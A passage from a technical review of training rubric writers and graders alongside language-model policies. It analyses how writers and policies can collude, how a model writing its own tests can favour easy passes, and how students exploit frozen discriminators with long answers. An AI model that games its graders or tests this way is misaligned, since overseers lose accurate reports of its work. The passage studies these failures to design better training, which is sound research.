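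This strategy didn't originate in training, however. The writer's prompt asks for a "dealbreaker" criterion with a weight such as 0.8, and tells the writer to state the answer in it when the question has a short, checkable one. At step 100, the criterion containing the number 144 already had 80% of the weight. In an untrained static baseline from Li and colleagues, the weight was just as concentrated as in the final rubrics, with 67.5% on one criterion. Training mostly added context around the number, which wasn't always helpful. At step 500 the criterion described 144 as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which gives 144 if the division comes before the squaring and 288 if it comes after.

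The writer has no answer key, so the number in the rubric comes from its own solution. If it failed to halve 24 to get each side, it would write 576. The final rubric also gives 15% for using the formulas correctly and 5% for a clear explanation, so a perfect solution ending in 144 would score 0.20, and a clear but mistaken one ending in 576 would score 0.85. Suppose six of the policy's eight answers are 144 and two are 576. GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and each right one −0.58, so the update pushes the policy toward the wrong answer.

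The writer's own training may or may not correct this. If the newer answer in a preference pair gives 144 and the older one gives 576, the gap is −0.65 and training discourages the criterion. If both give 144, the criterion doesn't separate them, and training doesn't penalize the error. But once the policy has learned to answer 576, the newer answer is wrong and the older one is right, so the gap is +0.65 and training rewards the writer for the error that caused the problem. This would be collusion between the writer and the policy, even though the frozen grader applies the criterion perfectly throughout.

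Because the same model writes the rubrics and acts as the policy, it is likely to be wrong on the same questions in both roles. Li and colleagues also trained separate models for the two roles. With separate models, the rubrics were slightly better for choosing between answers (48.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0%), and the policy's average stayed at 69.3. But both models started from Qwen3-8B, so they would still have shared many misconceptions.

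Li and colleagues don't report how often the answer stated in a rubric was wrong. On easier mathematics it was probably right most of the time, since EvoLM's final policy scored 95.8% on GSM8K and 94.5% on MATH. A comparison policy trained on the untrained model's rubrics scored about the same, 95.5% and 94.6%. Wrong answers are more likely on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and PopQA, which tests obscure facts. EvoLM's policy scored lower than the comparison policy on both, with 54.2% against 56.9% on GPQA and 30.5% against 31.7% on PopQA. But these gaps are small, and RACE, whose rubrics also include expected answers, reached 56.1% and 33.8%, so it's unclear from the scores whether wrong answers in rubrics did any damage.

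### A repeat of EvoLM that drifted back

Chen and colleagues repeated EvoLM's fixed alternation with the same two base models. For each label, the table gives the percentage in their run and in the original. "Readable" is the share of rubrics in a format software could parse ("validity" in the paper). "Overlapping" is the share of rubrics in which Gemini 3.5 Flash found two criteria where meeting one largely implied meeting the other. "Identical rewards" is the share of prompts on which all the policy's answers received the same score.

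| Step | Labels, original | Labels, repeat | Readable, repeat | Overlapping, repeat | Identical rewards, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.3 | 9 | 70 | 28 | 32 |
| 400 | 8.5 | 4 | 87 | 16 | 27 |
| 600 | 1.7 | 5 | 99 | 23 | 27 |
| 800 | 1.4 | 10 | 95 | 21 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 12 | 82 | 23 | 44 |

Both runs lost labels at first. The decline continued in the original run, but the labels came back after step 400 in the repeat. Readability rose to 99% and then dropped to 82%, although the paper's text describes the change as a fall from 70% to 82%.

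By the end of training, the rubrics from the repeat run looked much like those of an untrained model. They averaged 5.2 criteria of 60 characters each, and 10.6% of the criteria checked a constraint. The rubric for the rectangle question required "the correct maximum-area value" without stating that value.

A different prompt is the most likely reason that Chen and colleagues' repeat of EvoLM produced different rubrics. EvoLM's main prompt limited the writer to between two and five criteria and asked it to state short answers, and the repeat's rubrics follow neither instruction consistently. The format reward may have differed too. In Li and colleagues' tests, 99% of the final rubrics were well-formed when the reward included a term for format, compared with between 23% and 67% when it didn't. Chen and colleagues give neither the prompt nor the exact writer reward for their repeat, and each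 group tested its own set of 100 prompts. Together, the two results mean that rewarding a writer for separating answers doesn't automatically move it towards specific criteria, as happened in EvoLM.

The rise in identical rewards comes almost entirely from the last checkpoint. An increase from 29 to 44 prompts out of 100 is larger than sampling noise would usually produce, but it comes from a single run. Prompts with identical rewards provide no training signal for the policy, and the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000. EvoLM's original code discards these prompts and keeps sampling until it has 64 with differing rewards, so an increase could go unnoticed there.

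Chen and colleagues examined groups of answers with identical rewards in their own system, RACE. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. So the rewards were usually identical because every answer satisfied the rubric. The scores alone don't show whether the policy had become good, the criteria were undemanding, or the small grader was lenient.

RACE responds by retraining the writer when such saturation persists. It stores prompts on which the answers varied but the rubric failed to separate them, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring answers under the old rubric. A new rubric that produces a gap $m$ between those answers earns

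$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old gap. If the old gap was 0.1, a new gap of 0.05 earns 0.5 and anything from 0.1 upwards earns 1. This removes EvoLM's incentive to widen the gap without limit. The order of the two answers still comes from the old rubric, though, so the reward teaches the writer to preserve that rubric's mistakes. When the two old scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better.

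In RACE's run, labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9% and criteria with specific values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. The share of identical rewards stayed between 22% and 29%. When the much stronger GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, RACE's also beat EvoLM's, by 2.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 4.3 on JudgeBench. A strong grader makes fewer mistakes of its own, so this is some evidence that RACE's criteria were more valid as well as easier to apply. When Chen and colleagues returned RACE to a fixed schedule but kept its filtering, its RewardBench 2 score with the usual grader fell from 49.2% to 44.3%.

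Policy scores are a poor way to notice that rubrics have deteriorated. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, which used neither the format reward nor the score gap, only 23% of the final rubrics were well-formed, yet the policy averaged 69.5, slightly above the main system's 69.3.

### False criteria and repeated ones

People can judge whether a criterion is true, which text-matching rules can't do. Guan and colleagues had three annotators with experience of medical rubrics check the criteria that EvoRubric had accumulated for 20 medical prompts. The frozen grader here was the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

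EvoRubric's writer receives eight of the policy's answers and the existing criteria, then generates four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model checks these and rejects any it classifies as false, repetitive, trivial or otherwise unsuitable. The writer's reward has three main parts: the share of criteria that pass this check, the share that separate the eight answers, and how well the scores from one set agree with those from the other sets. EvoRubric stores up to ten good criteria per prompt for later use.

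Guan and colleagues also trained a version without the checker. The annotators judged the following criteria invalid at the end of training with the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Defect | No checker, 192 criteria | Checker, 157 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical facts | 30 (15.6%) | 4 (2.5%) |
| Duplicates an existing criterion | 15 (7.8%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Demands an irrelevant style | 10 (5.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
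| Rewards length for its own sake | 10 (5.2%) | 0 |
| Cannot be measured | 5 (2.6%) | 0 |
| Trivial | 5 (2.6%) | 0 |
| All invalid criteria | 75 (39.1%) | 8 (5.1%) |

Criteria about style, length or trivial points, which a grader can apply easily without learning much about quality, make up 25 of the 75 defects. Factual errors are the largest group, and they have little to do with how easy a criterion is to apply. A criterion that demands a wrong dosage can separate answers as well as one that demands the right dosage, and the reward for separating answers doesn't depend on which answers the criterion favours.

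Without the checker, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12.1% after the first pass through the data to 24.2%, 33.1% and finally 39.1%. The reward for agreement between rubric sets was active throughout but didn't stop this increase. All four sets come from the same model, which can repeat the same misconception in each.

With the checker, the share of invalid criteria was much lower but still rose from 1.1% to 5.1%. That is a rise from two criteria to eight, so it could partly be chance. The writer may also have learned what the checker misses, since the writer's reward depends on passing the check and the checker agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of decisions. The store of criteria may also contribute, because EvoRubric removes criteria once every answer meets them but can keep a false requirement that good answers never meet.

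The stored criteria also became less varied. Guan and colleagues counted those that were valid, distinct from each other and absent from the original rubric. With the checker, their share fell from 89.2% after the first pass (165 criteria) to 75.2% after the fourth (118 criteria). Most of the drop came from valid criteria that added nothing new, which rose from about 10% of the store to about 20%. Each redundant criterion may still favour the better answer, but together they give extra weight to a few qualities and leave others unchecked. The 14-billion-parameter model showed almost the same decline, from 91.6% to 76.3%.

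Removing parts of the system had different effects on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med. The system was trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on separate ones from the same benchmark. LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark, was not used in training.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Rubrics fixed before training | 38.9 | 53.0 |
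| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| EvoRubric without the checker | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| EvoRubric without the reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| EvoRubric without the agreement reward | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| EvoRubric without direct training of the writer | 41.6 | 49.9 |

Without the checker, the policy scored only 2 points lower on HealthBench but 6 points lower on LLMEval-Med, where it scored below the untrained model. A developer testing only on HealthBench would have seen a large gain over the untrained model, even though almost 40% of the sampled criteria were invalid. The reward for separating answers still helped, since removing it lowered the HealthBench score more than removing any other component did, down to the score with fixed rubrics.

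Annotators also compared EvoRubric's final answers with those of a policy whose extra criteria came from an untrained writer. Overall, they preferred EvoRubric's answers on 42% of 50 prompts and the other policy's on 28%. EvoRubric's answers won most clearly on conciseness and relevance but lost more often than they won on completeness. The narrowing of the criteria and EvoRubric's penalty for very long answers could both have contributed to this.

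### Better answers from worse rubrics

In the systems discussed so far, a rubric is useful to the extent that it helps a grader judge answers. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the rubric as a plan. Its policy, built on Qwen3-8B-Base, writes a rubric and then an answer that should follow it. A separately trained grader, frozen during reinforcement learning, checks whether the answer meets the criteria.

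Yu and colleagues compared three rewards after a warm-up in which the model imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reward scored the answer against the model's own rubric, one against a trusted rubric from the OpenRubrics dataset, and one combined the two. All three also rewarded the model for writing about ten criteria, to stop it from producing a short list of trivial ones. To measure rubric quality, they gave the rubrics to an untrained Qwen3-8B and had it choose between answers in RewardBench 2.

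| Training | Average answer score | Rubric quality |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Model's own rubric | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Trusted rubric | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

Training the model on its own rubrics improved its answers by 4 points but made judgments based on its rubrics 3.6 points less accurate. Programs check two of the three answer benchmarks, and the model gained on both, so the improvement in the answers is real. Judging accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points on factual questions, safety and staying on topic, but rose by 4.4 points on mathematics and 0.6 on precise instructions, two areas where criteria are often concrete.

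A rubric that helps a model plan its own answer can still be a poor test of other answers. "Open with a numbered list" may help the model organise its answer, but a grader that applied this criterion to other people's answers would reject good ones. The reward also gives the model no reason to include a requirement that it can't meet. An answer with a factual error that the rubric doesn't cover still scores full marks, and ten easy criteria satisfy the rule about length as well as ten demanding ones.

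Rewarding a model for following its own rubric added very little consistency between that rubric and what the model wrote next. With the reward, consistency rose from 58.9% to 69.0% on IFEval and from 60.2% to 75.5% on IFBench, but training on trusted rubrics alone raised it almost as much, to 68.7% and 75.1%. Yu and colleagues attribute the better answers to greater consistency, but that explanation doesn't account for the different effects on rubric quality.

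The trusted rubrics improved the model's own rubrics even though nothing compared the two directly. The model received feedback only on whether its answer met the trusted criteria. Writing a rubric that mentioned those criteria made a good answer more likely, so training indirectly rewarded such rubrics. But accuracy on safety fell from 66.2% to 59.3% even with trusted rubrics.

### Rewards for breaking ties

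Liu and Wang separated how well rubrics discriminate between answers from how faithfully they describe the task, while the other studies mostly combine the two. They first trained ReVeR's writer to imitate rubrics that a stronger model had produced from the prompt alone. They then trained it further with GRPO, keeping the 4-billion-parameter grader frozen. A rubric received a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scored higher and 0 if it scored lower or tied.

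Here "agreement with experts" is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of generated criteria that match an expert's with the share of the experts' criteria that the rubric covers. The other figures are percentages.

| Measure | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference accuracy | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| The same, averaging five judgments per answer | 73.5 | 73.8 |
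| Agreement with experts, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Agreement with experts, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules among the criteria, chat | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Hard rules among the criteria, instruction following | 66.1 | 52.5 |
| Tied pairs, chat | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Reward training made the criteria writer slightly better at picking the preferred answer and clearly worse at writing the criteria an expert would write. The gain in accuracy shrank from 1.0 to 0.3 points when the grader judged each answer five times. If the new criteria had been more valid, averaging out the grader's random errors should not have removed most of their advantage. It seems more likely that reward training mainly reduced ties and unstable verdicts, which repeated grading also does.

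The writer moved towards generic principles because of how ReVeR scores answers. An answer gets 1 point for each hard rule it meets and less than 1 point in total for the principles. If a rubric has three hard rules and both answers meet them all, the score is 3 to 3 and the writer gets no reward. If the writer adds one principle, such as accuracy, which the grader marks from 0 to 100, marks of 80 and 75 turn the tie into 3.79 against 3.74. Even if those marks were random, the preferred answer would score higher about half the time, so adding the principle would raise the expected reward from 0 to about 0.5.

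Ties became less common on chat prompts. Resolving the eliminated ties by coin flip would have raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but accuracy fell from 52.7% to 52.3%, so other verdicts must have become worse. Liu and Wang found that the grader was less accurate on pairs decided by principles than on pairs decided by hard rules.

The expert criteria that disappeared were often explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. If both answers in a training pair are in Spanish, the criteria writer gets no reward for including that rule. The rule still matters when a policy trains on the rubric, because without it an answer that switches into English isn't penalized.

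The loss of fidelity didn't clearly harm the policies that Liu and Wang trained. With GRPO, the policy trained on the reward-trained writer's rubrics averaged 57.4, compared with 56.6 for the imitation-only writer. When they instead used the rubrics to choose better and worse answers for the policy to learn from, the reward-trained writer's policy averaged 57.4 and the imitation-only writer's averaged 57.9. These differences are too small to favour either writer.

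EvoLM's criteria became more specific and ReVeR's became more generic, although both rewards favour criteria that separate answers. EvoLM's tiny grader struggled with vague criteria, so precise wording increased the score gap. ReVeR's grader could already check many precise rules by running code, and ties limited its writer's reward. Each writer changed whatever was limiting its reward with its particular grader.

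### Which changes are gains in clarity

A change improves clarity if the criterion keeps its requirement and the grader has less to guess. It reduces validity if the requirement becomes false, or if the rubric no longer favours the better answer because something important has gone. By this standard, the changes fall into different groups:

| Change | System | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Labels become explicit checks | EvoLM, RACE | Gain in clarity |
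| Labels return | Repeat of EvoLM | Loss of clarity |
| The rubric states the expected answer | EvoLM, RACE | Gain in clarity, and valid only if the answer is right |
| False medical requirements accumulate | EvoRubric without its checker | Loss of validity |
| Valid criteria repeat each other | EvoRubric | Narrower coverage |
| Rubrics suit the model's own answers | Think-with-Rubrics, own rubrics only | Probable loss of validity |
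| Generic principles replace explicit requirements | ReVeR | Loss of fidelity, and probably of validity where the requirement was real |

The third row could move in either direction, and EvoLM's published statistics don't show which, because they count a correct 144 and a mistaken 576 equally as specific values. To find out, someone would have to solve the questions independently and compare their answers with those in the rubrics.

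The losses also don't always make criteria easier to grade. False medical claims aren't especially easy to grade, and ReVeR's writer moved from rules that its grader could check with a program to qualities that the grader had to judge by reading. In the clearest losses, the reward didn't measure the problem. EvoRubric's rewards for separation and agreement didn't depend on whether a criterion was true, Think-with-Rubrics could reward an answer for meeting requirements that the model had chosen itself, and ReVeR's reward gave no credit for a rule that both answers met. A frozen checker in EvoRubric and trusted rubrics in Think-with-Rubrics each supplied some of the missing information, and in both cases the rubrics were better than without it.

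## What adversarial training changes

When a criteria writer and a grader share a reward, both can gain from the same shortcut. Adversarial training gives two networks opposite rewards, so no shortcut can benefit both. But adversarial pairs can have trouble converging, and a network can gain by raising trivial or false objections.

### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced. A *generator* $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial sample, such as a picture of a face. A *discriminator* $D$ receives real and artificial samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Both networks learn, and they push the same quantity in opposite directions:

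$$\min_G\ \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\ln D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1-D(G(z)))]$$

If the discriminator gives real pictures a probability of 0.9 and artificial ones 0.2, this quantity is −0.33. If the generator improves until its pictures get 0.5 while real ones stay at 0.9, the quantity falls to −0.80. Training usually alternates between the two networks. In theory, the game ends when the artificial samples match the real ones and the discriminator gives every sample a probability of 0.5. But the convergence proof assumes that each network's output function can be changed directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, because training changes their parameters instead.

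A common failure is *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. For example, if a generator is learning to draw digits and the discriminator is currently worst at judging 1s, the generator can do well by drawing only 1s. The discriminator then learns to reject 1s, the generator switches to 7s, and the two can cycle through the digits without the generator ever learning to draw all ten.

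### Circling and settling

The smallest game with this behaviour has two players who each control one number. One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With a step size of $\eta$, the gradient updates are

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\eta y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y+\eta x$$

If both players move at once, each update multiplies $x^2+y^2$, the squared distance from the equilibrium, by $1+\eta^2$. If they alternate, the second player responds to $x_{\text{new}}$ instead of $x$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ then stays constant, which keeps the pair on a closed loop for any step size below 2. This is what happens from the point (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5:

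| Step | Simultaneous | Distance from equilibrium | Alternating | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, 0.50) | 1.12 | (1, 0.50) | 1.12 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.00) | 1.25 | (0.75, 0.88) | 1.15 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.38) | 1.40 | (0.31, 1.03) | 1.08 |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.50) | 1.56 | (−0.20, 0.93) | 0.95 |

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results, and also that the average of the positions visited under alternating updates approaches the equilibrium. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) finds the same contrast in a wider class of games. In practice, people who train GANs mostly alternate, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). Heusel and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2017,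 the two time-scale update, which gives the two networks different learning rates so that the discriminator can keep up with a generator that changes more slowly.

By contrast, if a cooperative pair optimizes the same reward with small, exact steps, every update increases that reward, so the pair can't return to an earlier position. It settles, but may do so on a poor agreement, like the pair in the criteria game that stopped at 0.70 when 0.86 was available. This argument is weaker when updates are noisy or when the two phases use somewhat different rewards, as in systems like Rubric-ARROW.

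The formula for a writer and a grader has the same form as this game. With validity $v$, reliability $q$ and a chance $P$ of a correct verdict,

$$2P-1=(2v-1)(2q-1)$$

so $2v-1$ plays the part of $x$ and $2q-1$ the part of $y$. When both models try to raise $P$, they can end with valid criteria that the grader applies correctly, or with inverted criteria that it applies backwards. If the writer tried to lower $P$ instead, the equilibrium would be $v=q=0.5$, meaning criteria unrelated to quality and a grader that applies them at random. Making the writer and grader opponents would therefore defeat the purpose of having a rubric. The language-model systems below place the opposition elsewhere, usually between the model that writes the tests and the model that writes the answers.

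### A discriminator that keeps learning

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which applies the GAN idea to distillation, in which a small student model learns from the answers of a larger teacher. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score, and it learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's for the same prompt. The student trains with GRPO, using that score as its reward. The discriminator is therefore a grader without written criteria, anchored by the teacher's answers.

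Ye and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained one for two passes through the data on a frozen student's answers, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 updates, the student trained on this reward was exploiting the fixed discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. The student whose discriminator kept learning remained stable for thousands of updates.

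Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive a formula that helps explain the difference. If the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\tau(y\mid x)$ and the student gives it with probability $q(y\mid x)$, the best possible discriminator assigns the score

$$r^\star(x,y)=\ln\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

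where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. Suppose the teacher gives a long answer 20% of the time and the student does so 5% of the time. Long answers then score 1.56 higher than short ones, and the student learns to write more of them. If the student overshoots to 50%, an updated discriminator scores long answers 1.39 lower than short ones. A frozen discriminator would still score them 1.56 higher, so the student would keep going.

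GAD didn't entirely remove the drift towards longer answers. On the main test set, the average answer of a 14-billion-parameter student grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length. GPT-4o, the judge in their tests, scored the 14-billion-parameter student at 52.1 and the teacher at 51.7, so a high score can't just reflect close resemblance to the teacher. In nearly all the comparisons, though, human annotators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time, both to those of untrained students and to those of students that had only imitated the teacher.

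Adversarial training also needs a generator and discriminator of similar strength, because a generator learns little from a discriminator that always wins or can't tell the answers apart. A cooperative writer, by contrast, usually gains from a stronger grader. When Ye and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up for a 7-billion-parameter student, the score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from imitation alone.

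A discriminator updated on only the latest answers can forget how to catch earlier errors. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a student moves from inventing facts to refusing unhelpfully. The discriminator is then trained on refusals and may no longer penalize invented facts when they return. The student could then cycle between errors, as a generator can cycle through the digits.

Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 updates, while the student still learned only from its newest answers. This raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD across two students and three judges. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator did worse than chance on fresh answers once, compared with six times without the old comparisons. These failures were rare even without the old comparisons, and one run isn't enough to tell how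 much of the gain came from preventing them.

Old comparisons also slow the correction. In the example above, if half of the student's answers came from when it wrote long answers only 5% of the time, the penalty for overshooting to 50% would shrink from 1.39 to 0.42.

### A critic that names one likely error

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that gives reasons for its judgments, unlike GAD's discriminator, which gives only scores. The critic reads a generator's answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim in a biography. A frozen validator then checks the objection. If the answer fails the check, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. The rewards are reversed if the answer passes or the objection is invalid. The critic is in effect a criteria writer that writes one criterion at a time after reading the answer, and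 the validator is its grader.

The design relies on a simple identity. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ to prompt $s$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

$$\mathbb{1}[R(s,a,c)=1\ \text{for all}\ c]=\min_c R(s,a,c)$$

With a perfect critic, one check would be as good as checking everything. A weaker critic will miss errors, and the generator then gets rewarded for output that contains them.

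Wu and colleagues first tested this on short biographies, with 120 people as subjects for training and 50 for testing. The validator compared claims with Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Another method, which checked every claim, reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, while RLAC needed 77,000. A policy trained on a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

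Accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.1% at the start of training. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to the critic, which then often raised minor points or called correct claims false. Training discourages invalid objections, which get no reward, but a minor objection still gets the full reward if it is valid. Suppose a biography has a 10% chance of giving the wrong birth year and a 50% chance of giving the wrong box-office figure for a forgotten film. The critic's expected reward is five times as high for questioning the figure, even if readers would care far more about the birth year.

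Wu and colleagues then tested which parts of the system mattered, using Qwen3-4B. They replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, and separately they froze the critic. The counts are averages per biography:

| Version | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
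| Learning critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Adversarial training did not help without a reliable validator. With a random one, the generator ended up slightly worse than before training. Freezing the critic gave a marginally higher share of correct claims than letting it learn, but the generator achieved this by making fewer claims of every kind. With a learning critic, each biography contained about five more claims, of which almost four were correct. Whether that is better depends on how much the added errors harm the reader.

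The generator also evaded the frozen critic more easily, eventually passing about 81% of its checks, compared with about 60% of the learning critic's. In programming, where the critic proposes a test case, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the final programs was small, with 93.3% of HumanEval problems solved compared with 92.1%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

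The critic may also be rewarded when the validator makes mistakes. Wikipedia leaves out many true facts about minor figures. If the validator treats a claim as an error because it is missing from Wikipedia, the critic can gain by objecting to obscure but true claims, and the generator will learn to leave them out. Wu and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

### Programmers and test writers

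Suppose one model writes both a program and the tests for it, and its reward depends on the program passing. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the program returns the last number. It would pass a test with the list 1, 2, 3 but fail one with 3, 2, 1. If the model can read its own program while writing the tests, it can earn an easy reward by choosing tests like the first one.

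When one model writes both programs and the tests for them, it can gain reward by writing tests that its own programs pass easily. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-collusion" and avoids it by training two separate models from the same checkpoint. The programming model gets more reward when its programs pass more tests, and the test writer gets more when they fail. The test writer can be shown the program it is testing, because it no longer gains when that program passes.

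Each test consists of an input and the output that the test writer expects. The training code runs the input through a reference solution, which serves as the anchor. It discards inputs that don't run and corrects wrong expected outputs. It also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. Let $V$ be the share of new tests that were valid as written, and let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of old and new tests that the program passes. Once the Mistake Book has entries for a problem, the rewards are

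$$R_{\text{program}}=\tfrac12(p_{\text{old}}+p_{\text{new}}),\qquad R_{\text{test}}=\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac12(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{new}}+1)$$

When $\alpha=0.5$, all tests are valid and $p_{\text{old}}=0.8$, the programming model receives a reward of 0.7 and the test writer receives 0.8 if the program passes the new tests 60% of the time. If the new tests are harder and the pass rate is 20%, the programming model's reward falls to 0.5 and the test writer's rises to 0.9.

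When Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both reward terms proved necessary. With $\alpha=1$, which rewards only validity, the test writer drifted to trivial tests and the programming model's reward became inflated. This is rare direct evidence that a writer produces easy checks when nothing rewards it for finding faults. With $\alpha=0$, which rewards only difficulty, training became unstable, and a combined measure of the tests' correctness and their ability to catch bugs fell from 7.14 to 3.94.

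The next table gives the average score on three programming benchmarks. In the single-model version, the model wrote its tests from the problem description alone.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| The dataset's own tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model writes programs and tests | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
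| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 did best at every size, but it beat the single model by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The separation alone doesn't seem to explain this gain. When Wang and colleagues kept two models but hid the program from the test writer, the smallest model scored 55.00, below the single-model version. The gain seems to come from letting the test writer read the program, which the separation is supposed to make safe. Wang and colleagues argue that a single model would collude with itself if it could read its own programs, but they didn't train one to measure this.

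One example shows how reading the program can help the test writer. The task was to find all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a given target, without listing any set twice. An early program handled repeated numbers incorrectly but passed all the dataset's tests. After training, the test writer proposed the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, which exposes the bug.

The trained test writer also helped programming models it hadn't trained with. Wang and colleagues used its tests as a fixed set to train a fresh 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 56.75, compared with 55.40 for a model trained on an untrained writer's tests. They also used 3-billion-parameter test writers to choose the best of 16 programs. Replacing the untrained test writer with the trained one raised the score by 0.69 points when an untrained model wrote the programs, and by 0.36 when the test writer's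 training partner did. A test writer that had learned only its partner's weaknesses should have helped its partner more. The differences are small, but they show no sign of co-adaptation.

The Mistake Book, like the old comparisons in distillation, helps prevent forgetting. Without it, the smallest programming model's average score fell from 56.95 to 55.78, while the test writer's performance barely changed.

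### EvoRubrics is only partly adversarial

Ding and colleagues describe EvoRubrics as "adversarial co-evolution" between a writer and a policy. Both learn, while the grader is frozen. The policy's reward is the average score of its answer under several rubrics. The writer's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- the spread of the scores that its rubric gives to four answers, measured by their standard deviation
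- the diversity of its criteria, measured by how far apart their meanings are
- the rubric's similarity to a reference rubric that experts wrote
- its usefulness, measured by how much the policy's answers improve under the reference rubric after the policy revises them with the generated one

In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss, but here the policy and the writer can both gain. Suppose that all four answers score 0.2, so the policy's average is 0.2 and the spread is 0. If two answers improve to 0.8, the average rises to 0.5 and the spread to 0.3, which benefits both models. Their interests conflict only when the other two answers catch up, because the spread then falls back to 0 while the policy continues to gain. The usefulness term is explicitly cooperative, because it rewards the writer for helping the policy. The rubric writer in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators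 and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), which also has a frozen grader, has a similar incentive to create spread, since its reward is highest when half of the answers meet a criterion and half don't.

Spread also doesn't measure whether the better answers get the higher scores. A rubric that gives 0.8 to the two best answers and 0.2 to the two worst has the same spread as one that does the reverse. Ding and colleagues' examples include a rubric that penalizes useful advice, for a user who asks which signs of throat swelling need urgent treatment. One criterion takes away 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh breathing sound, and another takes away 6 for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. A good answer could lose 13 points, when the most it could earn is 32. The rubric also contradicts itself, since a further criterion awards 8 points for examples of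 warning signs. Ding and colleagues don't say how common such criteria were.

EvoRubrics reports results for its 4-billion-parameter version trained with parts of the writer's reward removed. Each removal lowered the policy's score on difficult HealthBench questions, from 36.6% of the available points to between 29.1% and 34.5%. Removing the reward for diversity or usefulness did the most harm on medical questions, and removing the reward for spread lowered scores on both medical and general tasks. A frozen, untrained writer gave better results than fixed expert rubrics but worse results than the full system. Because the frozen writer did not adapt, part of EvoRubrics' advantage over expert rubrics did not come from adversarial training.

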